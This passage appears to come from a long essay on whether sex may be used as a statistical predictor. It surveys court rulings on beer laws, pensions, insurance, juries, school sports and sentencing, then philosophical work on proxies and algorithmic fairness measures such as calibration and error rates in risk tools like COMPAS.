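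The figures were also weaker evidence than they looked, because the 2% arrest rate for young men probably includes people who were drunk but not driving. The Court's notes list 427 arrests of young men and 24 of young women for driving under the influence, a ratio of eighteen to one, and 966 and 102 for drunkenness. Only the combined totals, 1,393 and 126, match the eleven-to-one ratio between the reported rates. If so, the rate for young men arrested for drink-driving alone would be nearer 0.6%.

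Arrests also depend on what the police do, and the Court suspected that officers arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. In a roadside survey in Oklahoma City, 14.6% of male drivers under twenty and 11.5% of female drivers that age had more than a trace of alcohol in their blood. Since 78% of the young drivers were male, this implies about four and a half young men on the road with alcohol in their blood for every such young woman, mostly because more men were driving. Rehnquist replied that a legislature need not have perfect statistics, and that the stereotype of the wild young man might encourage young men to behave that way.

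The law was also a weak safety measure, because it prohibited selling the beer to young men but let them drink it. A young man could ask his girlfriend to buy it for him. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the majority, called the law an insult to all the state's young men and objected to "visiting the sins of the 2% on the 98%".

### Pensions and insurance

A defender of statistical discrimination could read *Craig* as a demand for better statistics. Two years later, nobody disputed the statistics before the Supreme Court in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). A public employer with about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees used sex to predict what each person's pension would cost. Women live longer on average and collect more monthly payments, so the employer deducted contributions from their pay that were 14.84% higher than men's.

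The Court ruled that requiring women to make larger pension contributions than men violated Title VII. The statute protects "any individual", and many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home less pay throughout their careers and would get nothing back for it. The Court reasoned that even a true generalisation about women did not justify disadvantaging a woman it did not fit.

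Unlike the removal firm, which could have used a lifting test, the employer could not find out who would die early. It argued that with equal contributions the men would subsidise the women. The Court answered that group insurance always involves subsidies, and that "nothing more than habit" makes one seem less fair than another. Healthy workers subsidise the medical benefits of sick ones, for example, and people who smoke or drink too much may subsidise the pensions of people with more moderate habits. The Court added that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite one, and that no employer could have set contributions by race. The employer was also selective about actuarial fairness, since it charged men and women equally for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer.

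The employer also said that it was really charging for longevity. But its scale divided people exactly by sex and only roughly by lifespan, so it was using sex as the criterion for its target, longevity.

One of the Court's footnotes bears on the employer who turns women down because they take more leave. When Congress debated the Equal Pay Act of 1963, a member proposed letting employers pay women less if women cost more to employ, for instance because of higher turnover. The bill's supporters answered that employers could deal with the causes of the cost, such as absence, without considering an employee's sex, and Congress rejected the proposal. An employer therefore cannot defend paying women less by citing their higher average cost, even if its figures for leave are accurate.

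Taken literally, the principle in *Manhart* would also protect an able applicant who fails a job test, since the test's generalisation is false of them. Title VII avoids this result by applying only to listed traits such as race, religion and sex. The ruling also protected women who went on to live to a hundred. The generalisation was true of them, so their complaint must have another basis. Under the Court's simple test, treatment is discriminatory if it would have been different but for the person's sex, as every woman's contributions to the scheme would have been.

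The judges refused to order refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have thought the practice lawful and because other workers and pensioners would have borne the cost. They also let employers give each retiree an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market, where a woman might get less per month than a man.

A 2004 European directive required insurers to charge men and women equal premiums, but let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 2012. The court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as in comparable positions, so an exception with no time limit contradicted its purpose. The court did not deny that sex predicts the cost of future claims.

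That is a narrower reason than the one in *Manhart*. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had given a broader reason. She argued that insurers were using sex as a stand-in for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure, and that convenience could not justify this. Either way, an insurer in the European Union can no longer charge Frank more than Maya because he is a man.

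In the United States, insurance rules vary by state. California stopped car insurers from using gender in 2019 but still let them use marital status, a practice that remained in dispute in 2026. Insurers again defend it by correlation, since they associate marriage with fewer claims. Marriage is more a matter of choice than sex is, but a widow did not choose to become single, and she may drive exactly as she did before her husband died. Underwood's worry about parole boards that favour married prisoners applies here too, because a discount for marriage makes premiums depend on a decision that has nothing to do with driving.

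The discount for married drivers is accurate only if marital status helps predict risk once age, mileage and driving record are known. If it doesn't, single drivers are paying more than equally risky married ones. If it does, abolishing the discount will make married drivers pay slightly more than their risk warrants. *Manhart* suggests that this need not be unfair. One of the studies it cites found that a married man of twenty could expect to live to 70.9 and a divorced one to 60.6, yet pension funds routinely let single workers subsidise married ones.

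### Jurors and cadets

American lawyers may reject a set number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), the state sued a man, J.E.B., for child support on behalf of a child it said was his. According to the U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, the state removed nine of the ten men who might have served and J.E.B. removed the tenth, leaving an all-female jury. Alabama used sex to predict jurors' sympathies, expecting men to side with the alleged father and women with the mother.

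The Supreme Court ruled that the state may not select jurors by sex. Alabama had offered almost no evidence that sex predicts how jurors vote, but the Court added that even a stereotype with some truth in it would not justify the practice. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but suspected that sex does sometimes influence jurors, so in her view the ruling made lawyers give up a criterion that might have helped them.

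The men Alabama removed lost very little in practical terms, and some probably preferred not to serve. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who also agreed with the result, said the injury was to their "personal dignity". This is close to Hellman's idea that a decision can demean someone whatever its effects, except that these jurors were men, and American courts have no history of treating men as unfit for juries.

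Two years later, the Supreme Court's *United States v. Virginia* (1996) dealt with a state military college that admitted only men and trained them by a deliberately harsh "adversative" method. Virginia treated sex as a predictor of the ability to benefit from this method. Its statistics amounted to expert opinion about typical male and female tendencies, such as that women do better in a cooperative atmosphere. The Court said judges must take "a hard look" at such claims.

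The Supreme Court then assumed that most women would not want the education the college offered, but ruled against Virginia anyway. The state could not use an estimate about most women to exclude those who were, in the Court's phrase, "outside the average description". The college already had to decide which men were suitable and could do the same for women. Virginia had set up a separate leadership programme for women, but the Court thought it a poor substitute because it lacked the college's military training and standing. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, objected that on this reasoning a single capable woman would be enough to defeat the men-only rule.

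The same opinion accepts that physical differences between men and women are "enduring", and courts have allowed some laws to reflect them. This is often called the real-differences exception, and it covers bodily differences that bear directly on what the law regulates. The name is slightly misleading, because the difference in longevity in *Manhart* was real too.

In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the Court let Congress require an unmarried American father, but not an unmarried American mother, to take an extra step before passing citizenship to a child born abroad, because a mother is necessarily present at the birth while a father may not even know of it. The father could legitimate the child, swear that he was the father or obtain a court order. The law survived partly because this step was easy. In 2017 the Court rejected a rule that required unmarried fathers to have lived in the United States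 for up to ten years and unmarried mothers for only one.

### School sports

Both sides relied on the Virginia case in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, which the Supreme Court decided on 30 June 2026. West Virginia bars students from girls' teams if their sex, as determined by their biology at birth, is male. B.P.J., a transgender girl, wanted to join her middle school's cross-country and track teams. She had taken puberty blockers and later oestrogen, and had not gone through male puberty. The Court heard her case together with one from Idaho and upheld both states' laws by six votes to three. All nine justices rejected B.P.J.'s claim under Title IX, the statute on sex discrimination in education. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson did so only because B.P.J. had conceded that "sex" in the statute means biological sex. She thought West Virginia's law might violate Title IX if the word were read more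 broadly. The justices disagreed mainly over equal protection.

The state used sex to predict the physical advantage that can make competition unfair or dangerous for girls. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion cites International Olympic Committee estimates that men have an advantage of 10–12% in most running and swimming events and more than 20% in most throwing and jumping events. B.P.J. accepted that the state could exclude boys in general, but argued that it could not exclude girls like her, for whom she said the correlation between sex and advantage did not hold.

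Kavanaugh replied that a law has to fit the overall problem, not every person. Many boys are slower and weaker than the average girl, and B.P.J. conceded that schools could exclude them from girls' teams. If one of these boys and a transgender girl are equally tall, strong and fast, but only she must be allowed to join, physical ability can't be the reason. He also didn't think judges could sensibly compare athletes one by one, especially when giving one student a place on the team may take one from another. Poor fit might matter if it affected "an especially large subclass", but otherwise the state didn't have to exempt anyone. He concluded that B.P.J. would lose even if she was right about the science.

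Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, denied that they wanted states to assess every athlete. She argued that a state must exempt a readily identifiable group if the rule does not serve its purpose for that group and the exemption would not endanger that purpose. She cited two cases about a New York law that let unmarried mothers, but not unmarried fathers, block an adoption. In 1979 the Court ruled for a father who had a real relationship with his children, and in 1983 it ruled against one who had none. The women who wanted to attend the military college were also a small minority. She considered *Nguyen* different because fathers had an easy way to qualify. West Virginia gave B.P.J. no such way, although it had let schools decide case by case until 2021.

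Sotomayor also distinguished B.P.J. from a weak boy. She reasoned that the state wants to remove only the advantage that comes from being male. A short, slow boy still has that advantage, because he would probably be even slower if he were a girl. B.P.J. claimed not to have it at all, and no court had settled that factual question. B.P.J.'s expert said that testosterone in the blood is the main known cause of the average athletic difference between men and women, while the state's expert said that some male advantage appears before puberty. Sotomayor would have sent the case back for a finding and took no position on who would win.

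The majority mentions that B.P.J. recently became state champion in the girls' shot put. Someone wins that title every year, so this does not settle the factual question.

Sotomayor seems to have the better argument about the earlier cases. She points out that in 1996 Scalia made much the same argument as Kavanaugh and lost. The test of overall fit is also odd because a very small group can hardly ever show that the fit is poor, however strong its members' complaint. If one in a thousand of the students excluded from girls' teams has no male advantage, exempting that student raises the rule's predictive value only from 99.9% to 100%. In five years, B.P.J. was the only transgender girl publicly known to have sought a place on a girls' team in the state.

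But sport differs from a military college or a removal firm in a way that supports the majority's position. The firm can replace sex with a lifting test. If a school instead opened the girls' race to everyone below a certain speed, it would let in slow boys and keep out the fastest girls. Ability cannot define the category, because the category exists so that girls can win. This explains why both sides accepted sex as the starting point. It is a weaker reason for refusing an exception, because a school could, without timing anyone, ask whether an athlete had gone through male puberty. But if the state's expert is right about advantages before puberty, that would be the wrong question.

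The majority confined much of its reasoning to sport. It said that in a typical job or educational programme, equal protection may often require the government to ignore a person's sex. It also did not decide whether schools may choose to admit transgender girls to girls' teams.

### A principle with gaps

Outside sport, the Supreme Court's language suggests that accuracy alone is not enough to justify a sex-based rule. Starr argues that courts reject such statistical justifications in principle but tolerate them in practice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The program took account of sex because women reoffend less often than men. Loomis argued that this use of sex violated his right to due process.

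The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument. It accepted that using sex made the tool more accurate, since a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, and that this accuracy benefited defendants as well as courts. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex in sentencing him. The court required warnings about the tool's limitations and said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

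Oklahoma had also used accuracy as its defence, and lost. The outcomes differed partly for a procedural reason. Loomis did not claim a denial of equal protection, so the Wisconsin court never had to apply intermediate scrutiny. Its ruling therefore does not show that the program would have passed.

Damages are another gap in how courts apply *Manhart*. The earnings tables that Starr describes lead to lower damages for a girl's death than for a boy's because they assign an individual girl the average earnings of women, which is the sort of reasoning *Manhart* rejected. Experts introduce the tables in testimony, so a judge may see them as evidence about this girl's future rather than as a rule about girls. The tables can be defended as an honest estimate of what she would have earned in an unfair labour market, though the pension fund's estimate in *Manhart* was also honest. Since 2020, California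 has prohibited reducing damages for lost earnings because of sex or race.

So a critic who uses the sex rejoinder can't simply cite the law to prove that deciding by sex is unfair. *Loomis* doesn't prove that it is fair either, because the court did not consider the most obvious objection.

### Which philosophical account fits

The accuracy of sex as a predictor explains few of these rulings. The Court admitted in *Craig* that it had previously struck down laws where sex was a much better predictor than it was in that case. Sotomayor quotes the legal scholar Mary Anne Case, who found that virtually every sex-based rule the Court rejected in the last quarter of the twentieth century was "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate".

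Group disadvantage explains some of these rulings. The opinion in *United States v. Virginia*, as excerpted by the National Constitution Center, forbids using sex "to create or perpetuate the legal, social, and economic inferiority of women". Hellman's principle fits that case and *Frontiero*. But the Court also protected young men in Oklahoma and male jurors in Alabama. Rehnquist objected in *Craig* that young men had suffered no history of discrimination that would entitle them to special protection, and he had a point if protection depends on group disadvantage. One could answer that any official distinction between the sexes reinforces old ideas about women, but Rehnquist knew this argument and thought it too general to be very persuasive.

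The judges most often say that the state must treat people as individuals. They can't mean using all the available information, as Lippert-Rasmussen does, because that would have required the pension fund to take sex into account. Eidelson's account fits the military college, which ignored what particular women had chosen and achieved, but it fits *Manhart* less well, because the fund had no comparable evidence about how long anyone would live.

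The courts' approach looks more like the general rule Arneson suggests. Courts forbid the use of sex even where it would improve a prediction, partly because states and employers have so often been confidently wrong about women. They make exceptions where physical differences between the sexes matter to the activity. The boundaries of such a rule will be somewhat arbitrary, which may be why the justices could agree that girls' teams are lawful and still disagree about B.P.J.

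The rule also needs a reason for singling out sex. Stevens gave one in *Craig* when he objected that sex is an accident of birth. Nobody chooses their age either, yet in 1976 the Court applied only the rational-basis test to a Massachusetts law that made state police officers retire at fifty, however fit they were. One of its reasons was that everyone who lives long enough reaches old age.

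## Leaving sex out of a prediction

An employer who accepts that she must not base decisions on sex can delete it from applicants' records before she or a computer program makes any predictions. Germany's largest credit bureau, Schufa, leaves gender out of its credit scores, as Hinsch (2026) notes in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*. Computer scientists call this approach blindness, or fairness through unawareness. It prevents anyone from using sex directly, but it may not remove what made using sex unfair.

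### How other features replace sex

Suppose a firm wants to predict which applicants will take long periods of leave, and its records of past employees do not mention sex. Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* describes a simple program the firm could use. It compares a new case with all the past ones, finds the five most similar, and predicts the outcome that most of them had. If an applicant's height, degree and last job resemble those of women who worked at the firm, most of those five will be women, and the program will predict that she will take as much leave as they did, even though nobody wrote a rule about women.

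Features that each reveal little about an applicant's sex can reveal it almost certainly when combined. Suppose an applicant has five features, each twice as common among women as among men, and that within each sex the features are unrelated to one another. If half the applicants are women, the odds that the applicant is a woman are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. According to Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, few researchers favour leaving a trait out, because programs can effectively recreate it from the other features.

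Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, call the extreme case a perfect proxy. Their example is race in criminal sentencing, but the idea applies equally to sex. A perfect proxy is a combination of features that captures the whole correlation between race and reoffending, so that adding race to the program would not change anyone's risk classification. In the terms used for the phone records, the combination screens off race, so deleting race from the data has no effect on the classifications.

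Davies and Douglas think that whether using a perfect proxy is as bad as using the trait itself depends on why using the trait was wrong. If it was wrong because it judged people by things they can't control, there may be little difference between the two, since most risk tools also use other uncontrollable features, such as age. If it was wrong because it harmed a group by sending more of its members to prison, using a perfect proxy does the same harm, since the same people go to prison.

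The firm could also delete every feature correlated with sex. But some of those features are useful for other reasons. More men than women study mathematics, for example, and studying it may help people become good programmers. Johnson argues that this creates a dilemma, because a program that keeps such features can reproduce the effects of using sex, while one that drops them risks being less accurate.

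### Women's risk scores

When the remaining features do not fully replace sex, deleting it changes the predictions, though not always in women's favour. Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 50% of the men and 35% of the women will reoffend, and four in five of these defendants are men. A score that ignores sex will give everyone with that record a 47% risk (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35%). A judge who detains people with a risk above 45% will detain the women, who would have been released if the score had included sex. The judge is still generalising about each woman from other people, most of whom are men.

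COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis, shows a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Downey, 2025) compared its ratings of 7,214 defendants with whether each faced a new charge within two years.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who faced a new charge | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| Predictive value of a high-risk rating | 63.5% | 51.3% |
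| Share of low-risk ratings that were correct | 67.0% | 75.7% |

The error rates were almost the same for both sexes, and the program was right about 65% of the time for each. But nearly half the women it rated high risk had no new charge, compared with just over a third of the men. At every score, women were less likely than men to face a new charge, and they received scores one or two points higher than men with the same risk. Downey concludes that decisions based on the scores are unfair to women and less effective than they could be, because courts may lock up lower-risk women and release higher-risk men.

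In a 2016 study subtitled "The Cost of Treating Women Like Men", Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp reported an error of this kind in a different instrument, the PCRA. The PCRA strongly predicted arrests for both sexes but overestimated women's risk of reoffending, according to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. The American Judges Association's *Risk Assessment* (2016) alerted judges who might be relying on flawed tools to the study.

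Downey's figures do not show why women's scores were too high. Leaving out sex could have this effect, but so could ranking women only against other women, as the instrument in *Loomis* did. Either way, the obvious remedies take sex into account. A court could add sex to the formula, or keep the scores and require a higher one before treating a woman as high risk. Downey calculates that cut-offs of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women would give a high-risk rating the same predictive value for both. But the false positive rate would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the court would miss 74% of the women who went on to face a new charge, compared with 31% of the men.

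These figures also depend on data that record new charges, not new crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that arrest data exaggerate racial differences in offending, so a program that seems less accurate when judged against those data may be better at predicting crime. Arrest data could exaggerate sex differences too. If police are more willing to let women go, as the Supreme Court suspected in *Craig*, women's scores overestimate their risk by less than Downey's figures suggest.

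### When a neutral trait stands in for sex

A law against using sex will achieve little if employers may use anything that reveals it, so courts need to decide which other traits to treat as proxies for sex. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, loosely based on a real case, a hiring program marks down graduates of certain women's colleges because few of them had succeeded as software engineers. Nearly all these graduates are women, but most women went to college elsewhere. Anyone who defines a proxy by its correlation with sex has to say whether both facts matter and how strong the correlation must be. Tschantz adds that a correlation can be strong in one city but absent across the surrounding state.

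The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz propose a more precise statistical test. A trait is a proxy for sex if it predicts the target *only* because it is correlated with sex. Suppose 70% of the men and 50% of the women a firm hires stay for five years. If graduates of women's colleges also stay 50% of the time, their degree adds nothing to the prediction once the firm knows their sex, so it is a proxy for sex. If only 40% of them stay, the degree improves the prediction even when the firm knows their sex, so it is not a proxy.

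In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) tests Prince and Schwarcz's account on two cases. In the first, the law forbids life insurers from using genetic information, but an insurer's program considers whether customers belong to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to have the genes, so the account gives the intuitively right answer that membership is a proxy for genetic predisposition.

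Her other case is unintentional redlining. A bank's program has no information about race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and it turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Postcodes also correlate with wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. The postcode is therefore not a proxy for race on Prince and Schwarcz's account, although it seems like one.

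Johnson's later account, based on causal history, handles the postcode better. As Hellman describes it, a trait is a proxy for a protected group if a chain of causes beginning with discrimination against that group explains why using the trait picks out the people it does. Housing discrimination helps explain where Black Americans live, so the postcode qualifies. The Facebook group probably does not, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. Height creates the same problem for sex. If the removal firm hired only people over five foot ten, it would exclude nearly all women, but women are not shorter because of discrimination.

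Under American constitutional law, the test is intention instead. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs. At the time, 97.7% of veterans were men, because the armed forces had kept women out of most positions. On Johnson's account, this history could make veteran status a proxy for sex. The Supreme Court ruled that the preference was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

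On the intention account, neither the Facebook group nor the postcode is a proxy, and programs would almost never use proxies, since their designers rarely tell them to exclude a protected group. Intention may also not be enough to make a criterion a proxy. American lawyers disagree, for example, about whether a college may prefer applicants whose parents have no degree in order to admit more Black and Latino students.

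Hellman thinks each account captures one way people use the word "proxy", and that usage cannot settle which account is correct. The important question is whether a court should treat the trait as if it were sex and demand an equally strong justification for using it. The answer depends partly on what discrimination is. If discrimination requires the decision-maker to consciously take sex as a reason, only deliberate proxies can count. If sex need only cause the worse treatment, a program can discriminate without anyone intending it to.

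The answer also depends on why sex is protected. Hellman thinks treating people differently by sex is especially likely to demean them. Wellesley is well known as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women, and a court should treat the two alike. A preference for applicants whose parents have no degree is much less likely to demean anyone than a preference based on race. The postcode is a closer case because lenders have a well-known history of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods.

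Other reasons for making sex a protected characteristic count against different criteria. If deciding by sex is wrong because nobody chooses their sex, then deciding by height is just as bad, but deciding by a Wellesley degree may not be, since Wellesley's graduates chose to go there. If deciding by sex is wrong because it holds women back as a group, a court should worry about any criterion that does so, such as penalising people for career gaps.

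Hellman's own reason does not easily explain what is wrong with perfect proxies. A program might pick out women from hundreds of small facts about when people shop and how fast they type. Nobody would recognise that combination as having anything to do with women, so it is hard to see how using it could demean them. But using it to reject applicants would exclude the same people as an open rule against hiring women.

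### Why the measures conflict

Downey's separate cut-offs gave men and women equal predictive values but very unequal error rates. The same conflict started the public argument about COMPAS in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program wrongly rated Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that the predictions were equally accurate for both groups. For sex the pattern is reversed, with similar error rates and unequal predictive values.

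The conflict follows from the definitions. Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people, PPV the predictive value, and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. The group contains *pN* people with the target, and the rule correctly identifies *p*(1 − FNR)*N* of them. Since PPV is the correct share of all positive judgements, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each correct one. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who lack the target gives the false positive rate:

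FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two terms are the same for both. The false positive rate then has to be higher in the group with the higher base rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
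| Will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly judged high risk | 350 | 175 |
| Wrongly judged high risk | 233 | 117 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.16 |

People who will not reoffend are three times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second. A court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.16 without changing the predictive value, but it would then miss 77% of the people in that group who will reoffend. Or it could raise the second group's rate to 0.47, which would reduce that group's predictive value from 60% to 33%.

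Computer scientists proved in 2016 that no procedure can equalise all three measures unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The proof does not show which measure matters for fairness, or that any of them does. A woman who will not reoffend might point to the false positive rate, because it measures how often the court is wrong about people like her. If she is rated high-risk, she might also point to the predictive value and complain that the rating is weaker evidence against her than against a man.

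### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that fairness requires neither equal error rates nor equal predictive values. In Hedden's example, each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The best rule for predicting whose coins will land heads is to predict heads if the labelled chance is above one half. In Room A, twelve people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins with each label land heads in exactly that proportion.

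| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

All three measures differ between the rooms, although the base rates are equal. The rule makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50. Yet it is applied to everyone's label in the same way, and each person would have received the same prediction in the other room. Hedden concludes that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness but do not constitute it.

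Calibration within groups is the only measure not ruled out. It requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given risk score who have the predicted outcome matches that score. If 60% of men with a given score reoffend but only 45% of women with that score do, the score is stronger evidence against a man than against a woman. By this standard, COMPAS treated women unfairly.

Critics object that room membership is unlike sex because being in Room B neither harms nor benefits anyone in life. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a prediction is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonable cost to others. Someone who demands equal error rates only for disadvantaged groups such as women can therefore accept Hedden's verdict about the rooms.

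An example by Fabian Beigang weakens this reply, because it concerns religion. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* adapts it to a court that counts youth as evidence of violent crime. In one county Muslims tend to be younger than Christians, and in another they tend to be older. The court will wrongly convict Muslims at a higher rate in the first county and Christians at a higher rate in the second, though it uses the same rule in both. The rule may be unfair to the young, but it is hard to believe that it is biased against both religions.

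Lily Hu raises a different objection. She points out that a score cannot be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. It may be calibrated for women as a whole but not for women over fifty, so equal calibration for men and women does not ensure that a score means the same thing for everybody.

Calibration can also require the use of sex. Hedden imagines coins without labels. All we know is that those in Room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and those in Room B a 0.3 chance, so we can produce calibrated scores only by using the room. If fairness required both calibration and ignoring the room, we could not be fair. Hedden would be inclined to give up the second requirement and keep calibration.

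This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks fairness always means leaving sex out of a prediction. But a court could judge people by sex alone and still have calibrated scores. If it gave every man in Downey's data a risk of 47.3% and every woman a risk of 35.7%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated for both sexes. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

### Equal predictive values instead of forbidden traits

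Hinsch defends equal predictive values as the one formal test of a fair procedure. He used to judge profiles by the share of true cases they detect and their false positive rates, but now thinks this was a mistake. His main reason is that a false positive rate describes people who lack the target. If a bank already knew which applicants those were, it would not need a prediction. The bank does know which applicants the program has rated a bad risk, and the predictive value measures how often such ratings are correct. Unequal error rates may also reflect only unequal base rates, as the formula shows.

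Sometimes, however, people do know the truth about their own case. An airline passenger who is certain that he has no bomb can work out his risk of being stopped by mistake from the false positive rate. Hinsch replies that the security staff do not share his knowledge and need not always act as if they did. His reply is more convincing for loans than for criminal verdicts. Borrowers may not know whether they will repay, but an innocent defendant usually knows that she is innocent, and protecting people like her is one of the main purposes of a trial.

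Hinsch also rejects fixed lists of forbidden traits. He thinks that whether a trait justifies unequal treatment depends on the purpose and context of the decision. The lists omit traits such as lifestyle and educational record, which cause much disadvantage, while laws that protect age still let insurers charge young drivers more. A list also can't explain why discrimination is wrong. If sex is on it because women have suffered discrimination, we must already know what made their treatment wrongful. Hinsch would require equal predictive values, a proportionate burden on each person, and a just overall distribution of benefits and burdens.

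The coins are a problem for this view too, because the predictive values in the two rooms are unequal and nobody seems to have a complaint. Limiting the test to demographic groups would not by itself help Hinsch, because he defines these as classes of people with shared attributes, which would include everyone in Room B. To count women as a group but not the people in Room B, he needs to explain why sex matters and room membership does not, and he has given up the list that would have settled this.

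Hinsch's test also can't be applied when a decision depends entirely on sex. If a court convicts every man and acquits every woman, we can calculate how often its convictions of men are correct, but there are no convictions of women to compare them with. Hinsch would have to object to this court on other grounds, such as the disproportionate burden it places on innocent men.

### Holding innocence fixed

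Marcello Di Bello, Nicolò Cangiotti and Michele Loi start from equal error rates but ask what makes the rates differ. Their principle in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* is that a socially salient trait should not change an innocent person's risk of conviction. For sex, it requires:

P(convicted | do(man), do(innocent)) = P(convicted | do(woman), do(innocent))

"Do" means that we imagine setting a fact instead of observing it. We imagine changing an innocent defendant's sex, along with whatever their sex causes, while keeping them innocent. The risk of conviction should stay the same. A court that convicts only men fails, since changing a man to a woman takes the risk from 100% to zero. The rule for the coins passes because changing someone's room would change nothing else, and Beigang's court passes with respect to religion because becoming a Christian does not make anyone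 older or younger.

The principle does not require courts to ignore protected traits. If segregation means that witnesses more often see innocent Black people near crime scenes, the authors think a court should give testimony that a defendant was near the scene less weight when the defendant is Black. Di Bello and O'Neil would likewise give less weight to a white witness's identification of a Black suspect. Fairness might sometimes require a court to consider a defendant's sex in the same way.

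They also want to allow ordinary identification evidence. If a burglar left size ten footprints, the police may look for someone with size ten feet, even though that person will usually be a man. They say that sex then affects the verdict only through guilt, because the evidence is a match between the defendant and traces of the crime. This isn't obviously right, because an innocent man is more likely than an innocent woman to have size ten feet and so match the print. If most burglars are men, most footprints will count against men, and innocent men will run a higher risk of being convicted than innocent women.

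Di Bello and his co-authors leave open whether their principle applies outside trials. COMPAS might well satisfy it with respect to sex, since Downey found almost identical false positive rates for men and women. Observed rates, however, are only a rough guide to what would happen if someone's sex were different. If COMPAS does satisfy the principle, its scores could be acceptable under it even though Hedden and Hinsch would both call them unfair to women.

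A deeper objection is that we may not be able to imagine changing a person's sex while holding other things fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that social expectations are part of what it is to be male or female. If people steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it, an interest in mathematics may be part of being male in that society, rather than a separate effect of it. A program that favours mathematicians would then be using sex even if its data did not record anyone's sex. Naftali Weinberger replies that we can study the signals of sex instead, such as the name on an application. Di Bello and his co-authors suggest treating sex as part of the structure of the whole causal model, but leave the details for later work.

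The principle also covers only protected or socially salient traits, and the authors say that choosing these traits requires moral judgement and policy decisions. The principle therefore allows an innocent person with a feature like F, which nobody regards as socially salient, to face a much higher risk of conviction than other innocent people. Under Di Bello and O'Neil's earlier account, that person would have had grounds for complaint. The newer principle is easier for courts to accept because it permits more evidence, but it depends on the assumption that sex deserves special protection.
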